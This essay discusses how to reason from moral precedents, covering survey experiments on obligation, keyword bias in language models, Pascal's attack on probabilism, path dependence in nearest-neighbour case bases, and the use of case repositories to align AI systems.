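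In the first experiment, participants rated each act on three separate 100-point scales: impermissible to permissible, bad to good, and optional to obligatory. The overall average rating was near the midpoint. Relative to that average, participants rated the less generous acts 17 points closer to bad but 9 points closer to permissible, and the generous acts 33 points closer to good and 28 points closer to permissible. They regarded both kinds as optional. When a new group rated the acts as right or wrong instead of good or bad, they still rated the less generous ones closer to wrong than right, and closer to permissible than impermissible.

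Later experiments suggested why. Participants' views about whether someone had a right to do something predicted whether they found it permissible, but not whether they found it wrong. Their views about whether a good or bad person would do it predicted how wrong they found it, but not how permissible.

These results support keeping several scales, but they also show a problem with the two questions. Many people would say it is wrong to refuse to swap seats, so Nora's method would record the swap as obligatory even though they think it is optional. She should instead ask whether the passenger has a duty to swap, or is within her rights to refuse. Trolley-style dilemmas wouldn't have shown this problem, because Murray and colleagues found no similar separation when people judged sacrificing one person to save others.

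Praise and blame don't divide neatly either. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, asked 150 Americans to name one action that is a duty and another that goes beyond duty, then rate both from 1 to 7.

| | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |
| People should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 |

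The differences are in the direction Urmson would expect, but people gave some praise for duties and some blame for omitting good deeds they had described as beyond duty. A merit question about praise alone would therefore pick up many obligatory acts. This does little harm if Nora looks at merit only after ruling out a duty. The high ratings for "people should do it" in both columns also fit McNamara's view that "ought" is weaker than "must".

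In further experiments, people who saw someone praised for an action inferred that the action was less common and less required. Praise in a record of past cases may thus lead readers to think that the act was optional, even if whoever gave it meant only to encourage people to do their duty. The agent's role also matters. Anderson and colleagues point out that saving a life would probably count as supererogatory for an engineer but not for a physician. If Nora were an off-duty doctor, the case that she was obliged to help the stranger might be stronger.

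### How language models read "must" and "should"

A programmer with thousands of old verdicts in ordinary prose might ask a language model to label them. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found a danger in this. They took sentences about duties and others about everyday common sense, and added words such as "must" or "should" to some of them. People and GPT-4o then scored from 0 to 5 how clearly each sentence expressed an obligation.

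| Sentences | People, without the words | People, with them | GPT-4o, without the words | GPT-4o, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday common sense | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

The wording influenced people too, but they could still tell the two kinds of sentence apart. GPT-4o relied almost entirely on the wording. It missed real duties when the description lacked a "must" and mistook ordinary advice, such as that you should have an umbrella when it rains, for a duty.

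The main prompt may explain part of this effect, because it asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a term a linguist could reasonably apply to any sentence containing "must". But the effect persisted when the prompt asked whether the sentence was an obligation in its context. Giving the models worked examples with reasoning reduced it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a programmer should repeat the test on the model that will do the labelling, for instance by giving it the same verdict worded with and without "should".

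Cases written up by a model could cause the opposite error. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared text by people with text by language models, including advice on personal problems from eleven models. Overall, the models used words of obligation less often than people did, and the gap was largest for "should", "have to" and "had to". This was a study of style, so it doesn't show that the models recognised fewer duties. But if one model describes a case without those words and another depends on them to detect a duty, the case base may list an obligatory act as permissible.

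## Why past verdicts should count, and when to revise them

Every method so far takes the stored verdicts as given. Why should Nora care about a past verdict on a bleeding cyclist? For courts, the answer is fairly clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the judges made it give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. In common-law systems, later courts may have to follow a decision with practical authority even if they think it was wrong.

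No court enforces moral precedents, and people don't usually treat even their own past decisions as binding. If they come to doubt one, they reopen the question. So Nora needs some other reason to consider precedents. They might be evidence of what is right, a guard against inconsistency, a record of what a community accepts, or settled points that people with different principles share.

### Testing four grounds on a mistaken precedent

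In precedent F, a judge required someone to break a promise to a dying aunt to help a neighbour with a sprained wrist. If the judge was wrong and the helper should have gone to the aunt, does the verdict still give anyone a reason to follow it in a similar case?

If precedents are evidence, F counts only until somebody discovers the mistake. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* mention some reasons to trust appeal courts: their judges are more experienced, sit together and have more time. Whoever judged Nora's precedents may have had similar advantages over her, since she has only a few minutes at the roadside. Treating precedents as evidence suits a weighted vote, because evidence can be strong or weak.

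Some philosophers doubt that people should take moral verdicts from others. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgement on someone else's word, but sometimes reasonable to revise one. On this view, other people's verdicts are evidence about how reliable Nora's own judgement is, not about the drive itself. If she was sure she should drive and then learned that careful judges had forbidden similar trips, she should think again. If she had no opinion, she couldn't reasonably adopt theirs. This would be a serious problem for a program that gives only a verdict, but less serious if Nora can read the precedents, because the facts of B may help her see for herself why a deathbed promise matters.

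According to the encyclopedia, consistency is no reason to follow F if it was wrong, even though the next helper is in the same position as the last: "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." If a judge treated someone too leniently, that person was lucky. If a judge treated someone too harshly, treating a second person the same way does nothing for the first.

Consistency matters more when neither answer is a mistake. When an innocent buyer pays for stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. These rules may be equally good, but once a court has adopted one, the next buyer can fairly expect the same treatment. Similarly, if a hospital lets one nurse leave a shift to visit a dying friend, when it could equally well have refused, a second nurse in the same position could complain if the hospital refused. Nora isn't allocating anything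 among people who could make that complaint, so consistency gives her much less reason to repeat an arbitrary choice.

The third ground changes what counts as a mistake. If the case base records what a community accepts, F is accurate as long as the community accepted it, even if everyone was wrong. Such a record helps people predict how others will decide, and plan accordingly. According to the encyclopedia, predictability can sometimes justify following a mistaken legal decision, but only when it outweighs the harm of keeping a bad rule.

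Expectations alone are a weaker argument. A firm that orders stationery once doesn't owe the supplier a second order, and F doesn't entitle anyone to expect others to follow it. An established practice can still affect what Nora ought to do. If everybody in her town stops for injured strangers, her friend may have taken the promise to include that exception.

The fourth ground comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people settle legal disputes without settling their philosophical differences. They agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both support a speed limit. Sunstein values such agreements because they promote social stability and let people show respect for each other, and his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* suggest that they matter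 well beyond the law. The members of the research commission that Toulmin described likewise agreed on cases but not on principles.

If everybody accepts F, this ground gives a doubter some reason not to reopen it, since arguing about F again could lead to arguing about everything else. But a point stays settled only while people agree on it. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes, one of Sunstein's examples of a fixed point in American law was *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. People can also agree because those who would object had no say.

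The last three of the four grounds can justify following a mistaken verdict for the sake of fairness, planning or peace, mostly within institutions, but none of the four makes the verdict right. Nora wants to know what she ought to do tonight, so for her the precedents matter mainly as evidence.

### Probabilism and the obliging confessor

Relying on respected authorities can go badly wrong, as it did in the Catholic debate over *probabilism*. According to *The School of Salamanca*, a dictionary of the period's legal and political language, calling an opinion probable in scholastic Latin chiefly meant that good reasons or authorities supported it. Probabilists held that a person may safely act on a probable opinion even if the opposite is more probable. The Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina advanced this view in the sixteenth century, and many Jesuits later defended it.

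Pascal attacked Jesuit casuistry in *The Provincial Letters*. In *Letter V*, dated 20 March 1656, the narrator tells a Jesuit that he finds fasting difficult. The Jesuit asks whether he has trouble sleeping without supper, and is delighted to hear that he does. A handbook by Escobar, compiled from twenty-four Jesuit authors, excuses such people from fasting. The narrator admits that he could eat a little in the morning and have his supper at night, but Escobar also rules that nobody is obliged to change the order of his meals.

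The Jesuit then explains the theory:

- One "grave doctor", meaning a serious and learned theologian, can make an opinion probable.
- When two such theologians disagree, both opinions are probable.
- The person who wants advice may follow whichever opinion suits him, even if it is the less probable and the less safe.
- An adviser may recommend an opinion he thinks false, if some learned person holds it and the questioner would like it better.

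Under these rules Nora could choose either act, since A supports driving and B supports going to her friend. This differs from the view that both acts are permissible, because one of them may well be wrong. The rules would still let her choose it because a respectable judge had once approved something similar.

The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of authors grows. Suppose an act is wrong, and each of Escobar's twenty-four authors has an independent 10% chance of permitting it by mistake. The chance that at least one permits it is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. A majority would almost never permit it. The rival doctrine of *probabiliorism*, under which people should follow the better-supported opinion, is therefore much closer to a weighted vote.

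Pascal was hostile to the Jesuits and chose his quotations to make them look ridiculous. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the extreme version of probabilism, which accepted even slightly probable opinions, but in 1690 Alexander VIII also condemned the opposite extreme, which let people take a liberty only when they were certain it was allowed. *Scholastic Approaches to Reasonable Disagreement* argues that historians have underrated the controversy, and that it produced the first detailed European theories of how to handle disagreement between competent judges. Probabilism is right that when competent theologians disagree about an act, a confessor should hesitate to condemn somebody who sincerely followed one of them. But this only justifies leniency after the act, and Pascal was attacking people who looked for a convenient opinion beforehand.

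### When the order of cases decides the verdict

In the sixth of *The Provincial Letters*, Pascal's Jesuit also explains how a new opinion becomes safe. A theologian puts it forward, and if the Church goes long enough without objecting, its silence counts as approval. A case base can unintentionally give weak verdicts the same sort of undeserved standing if each new verdict becomes a precedent for the next.

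Suppose some cases differ only in how many days' notice a person gives before cancelling an appointment. Cancelling with 0 days' notice is forbidden, and cancelling with 10 is permissible. Two new cases arrive, one with 4 days' notice and one with 6. The judge uses the nearest-neighbour rule and adds each verdict to the case base.

| Order of arrival | Case at 4 | Case at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 6 | Forbidden (nearest precedent: 0) | Forbidden (nearest precedent: 4) |
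| 6, then 4 | Permissible (nearest precedent: 6) | Permissible (nearest precedent: 10) |

Two judges could start with the same precedents and apply the same rule to the same two cases, yet disagree about both because they decided them in different orders. This is called *path dependence*. If new verdicts did not join the case base, the case at 4 would be forbidden and the case at 6 permissible in either order.

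A run of borderline cases can move the boundary a long way. It starts at 5 days' notice, halfway between the precedents. A case at 4.9 is forbidden, which moves the boundary to 7.45. A case at 7.4 is then forbidden, which moves it to 8.7, and a case at 8.6 moves it to 9.3. After these three verdicts, cancelling with nine days' notice is forbidden, although it was clearly permissible at the start.

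A plain weighted vote doesn't help. Let similarity be 1 minus a tenth of the distance. If the case at 4 comes first, "forbidden" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The case at 6 then gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 for "forbidden" and only 0.6 for "permissible". The verdict at 4 won narrowly but now counts at full weight. It also adds no new evidence, because the judge calculated it from the two existing precedents.

One repair is to let only fresh judgements vote and keep calculated verdicts as a record. Another is to multiply a calculated verdict's vote by its winning margin. The margin at 4 was 0.2, so its vote on the case at 6 falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and "permissible" wins there by 0.60 to 0.56. If the case at 6 comes first, "forbidden" wins at 4 by the same scores. The discount removes the order effect here, but it may not in every case base.

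Path dependence is less of a problem when precedents serve fairness between people. If either rule about stolen goods is acceptable, it doesn't matter much that the first case to reach court decided which one applies. But the order in which people happen to cancel appointments is no evidence of how much notice they ought to give.

### Distinguishing, reinterpreting and overruling

Courts have three main ways to avoid an unwelcome precedent. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) uses an invented series of cases about animals on planes to compare them. The comparison is based on the reason model, in which each decision ranks the reasons on one side above those on the other.

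In the first case, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on a leash or in a cage. The court sides with the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. In the second case, the animal is a leashed dog that also poses a risk, but it is the passenger's assistance animal. The court can side with this passenger by *distinguishing* the crocodile case, where the passenger didn't need the animal's assistance. The first decision stands, and the case base gains a new ranking that places the need for an assistance animal above the risk.

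The third passenger has an assistance dog that is not on a leash. The second decision favours this passenger, because the court's only stated reason was that the dog was an assistance animal. A court that wants to side with the airline could *reinterpret* that decision as resting on both the dog being an assistance animal and its being on a leash. This removes from the case base the information that assistance alone ranks above the risk. *Overruling* goes further and removes the precedent with everything it implied.

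Mullins regards reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, because it keeps the old result on the old facts. If courts used it without restraint, every precedent would apply only to its own facts, and the reasons judges gave would no longer constrain anyone. Pascal's Jesuit gives an example of this abuse. A pope had ruled that assassins could not take sanctuary in churches, so the casuists defined an assassin as someone who kills for money, which meant that people who killed as a favour to a friend could still claim sanctuary.

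Distinguishing needs limits too, or a difference as trivial as melting ice cream could free a judge from a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter test, in which the judge must assume the earlier decision was correct and ask whether the new difference would justify a different one. The judge can't cite a fact that was also present in the old case, because that would imply the old verdict was wrong.

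Distinguishing leaves both A and B in place. If Nora drives, she can say that the neighbour in B didn't need a hospital. If she goes to her friend, she can say that nobody in A was dying. Either difference is serious enough to pass the stricter test.

Reinterpretation would narrow either B or F. The person left behind in B was the helper's own parent, so a judge could decide that B protects only promises to dying parents. This would remove the contradiction, since F concerned an aunt. But if F was the mistake, the judge would have weakened a sound precedent to protect a bad one, and B would no longer support promises to dying friends.

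Deleting A or B would be worse. With all five original precedents, the weighted vote forbids the drive by a margin of 0.13. Without B, the drive becomes obligatory by 0.33, and without A, it is forbidden by 0.44. Either deletion turns a close vote into a fairly confident one in the direction the editor chose, and anyone who saw only the result wouldn't know that a strong precedent had pointed the other way.

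Deleting B would also mislead later users. Someone deciding whether to leave a dying parent to help a neighbour with a sprained ankle would find A the closest remaining precedent and conclude that leaving is obligatory. A and B were never inconsistent, so neither needed revising. If Nora is in a genuine dilemma, both precedents are correct, and deleting one would remove the evidence of that dilemma.

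F contradicts B, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which has the ranking wrong. Somebody has to judge both cases again to find out. If F is mistaken, correcting its verdict is better than deleting the case, because a corrected F would forbid leaving a dying aunt for a sprained wrist, which supports B. The old verdict should stay on file, marked as overruled and with the reason, in case the correction was itself a mistake.

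### Adjusting cases and principles to each other

*Reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is a way of revising both principles and verdicts. A judge starts with the verdicts that seem most secure and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a verdict conflict, the judge gives up whichever seems less secure, and repeats this until the principles and verdicts fit together.

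Suppose Nora tries the principle that urgent injuries outrank promises. It explains A and F but not B. She is surer of B than of the principle, so she drops the principle. She then tries another, that promises to the dying outrank injuries unless the injury needs a hospital. This explains both A and B, implies that she should drive, and gives her a reason to reject F that doesn't depend on counting precedents.

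A third principle, that promises to the dying outrank injuries unless a life is in danger, fits the precedents just as well. Under it, Nora should go to her friend if the stranger will survive the night. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to choose between such principles, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains. A judge first discards any theory that fails to fit the important precedents, then chooses from the rest the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Nora would then ask which exception is easier to defend. Perhaps hours of pain on an empty road are reason enough to break a promise, even when the injury isn't fatal. The precedents narrow her options, but she needs a moral argument about the case itself to choose between those that remain.

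Sunstein thinks convictions about particular cases deserve priority over general theories, and that there may be no test of truth in law beyond making those convictions cohere. In ethics, coherence seems too weak a test. A slaveholding society could have made its verdicts and principles fit together neatly, and a test of coherence would then have confirmed its prejudices. The test can correct them only if somebody brings in a case or principle that doesn't fit.

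### Who supplies the cases

Someone has to choose the cases that go into a case base, and that choice affects every later vote. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to share the work between experts and the public. Their cases are questions that people might ask an AI system, and the verdicts are about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. They tried out parts of the process on legal advice:

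1. Collect a few realistic questions. They gathered 33, many of them from the Reddit community r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy.
2. Ask experts what matters. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts considered several types of answer, from a refusal to specific advice, and explained what would make each appropriate. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated and whether children played its games.
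3. Have a language model write variations. GPT-4 changed one detail at a time, such as whether advertisers also collected data and whether they shared it with the company.
4. Ask members of the public to rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer would be, and to improve the invented cases.

Feng and colleagues meant the repository to supplement written principles. They point out that broad policies don't show a system what to do when values conflict or when communities differ. A community can also build its own repository and use it with different models.

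The third step produces the most useful pairs for learning weights, since the cases in each pair differ in a single feature. The fourth step needs more care. Feng and colleagues suggest that a case may be a poor precedent if it lacks key details or if people take no firm stance on it. Removing cases that lack key details makes sense. But people may take no firm stance because the reasons on both sides are strong, and removing these cases would leave the repository with no warning that a new case might be equally hard.

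### Cases or written principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a broader argument for using cases. Nicholas Caputo wrote the first version in spring 2024 and later began working with Feng's team. His main objection to written principles is that they are vague. If developers tell a model to be fair, its interpretation depends on what "fair" meant in its training data. A set of decisions about fairness makes the word's meaning more definite, and people can often agree on the decisions without agreeing on a definition.

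Principles can also be dangerous when nobody checks them against cases. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilization of a woman. Caputo reports that Sunstein faults Holmes for relying on a very general principle of public welfare without testing it against more specific ones. The criticism is fair, but Pascal's confessors did plenty of harm using particular cases. Both Holmes and the confessors used only the material that supported the answer they wanted.

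Caputo also has several objections to Feng and colleagues' design for the repository, including bias in the choice of features. Experts decide which differences are worth testing before the public sees a case. If no expert thinks of the advertisers, nobody will judge a case that depends on them. Caputo would have a language model explore possible variations without expert guidance. That might turn up features the experts missed, but a model also tends to vary some features more than others, and its tendencies are harder to question than an expert's.

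A repository that stores only the average public rating of each case could also hide minority views. Something similar happened when Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write principles for a model. Two groups disagreed sharply over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the final list followed the majority.

The last objection is about legitimacy. People who rate answers from 1 to 5 have no say in how a system extends their ratings to new cases. When a court stretches a statute too far, the legislature can correct it with a new law. Caputo thinks the public should have a similar way to discuss and correct the analogies a model draws.

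Caputo therefore suggests combining the two approaches. People would first choose principles, and a model would write cases to test them. The same people would then judge the cases and give reasons. If people who chose different principles reached the same verdict on a case, that case would become a settled point in Sunstein's sense.

This is a promising way to find such points, because it checks for agreement across groups instead of relying on the overall majority. Nobody has yet shown that it works, and someone would still have to decide how much agreement is enough. Suppose 95% of the people who chose fairness and 60% of those who chose liberty give the same verdict. The overall majority is large, but the second group is still divided.
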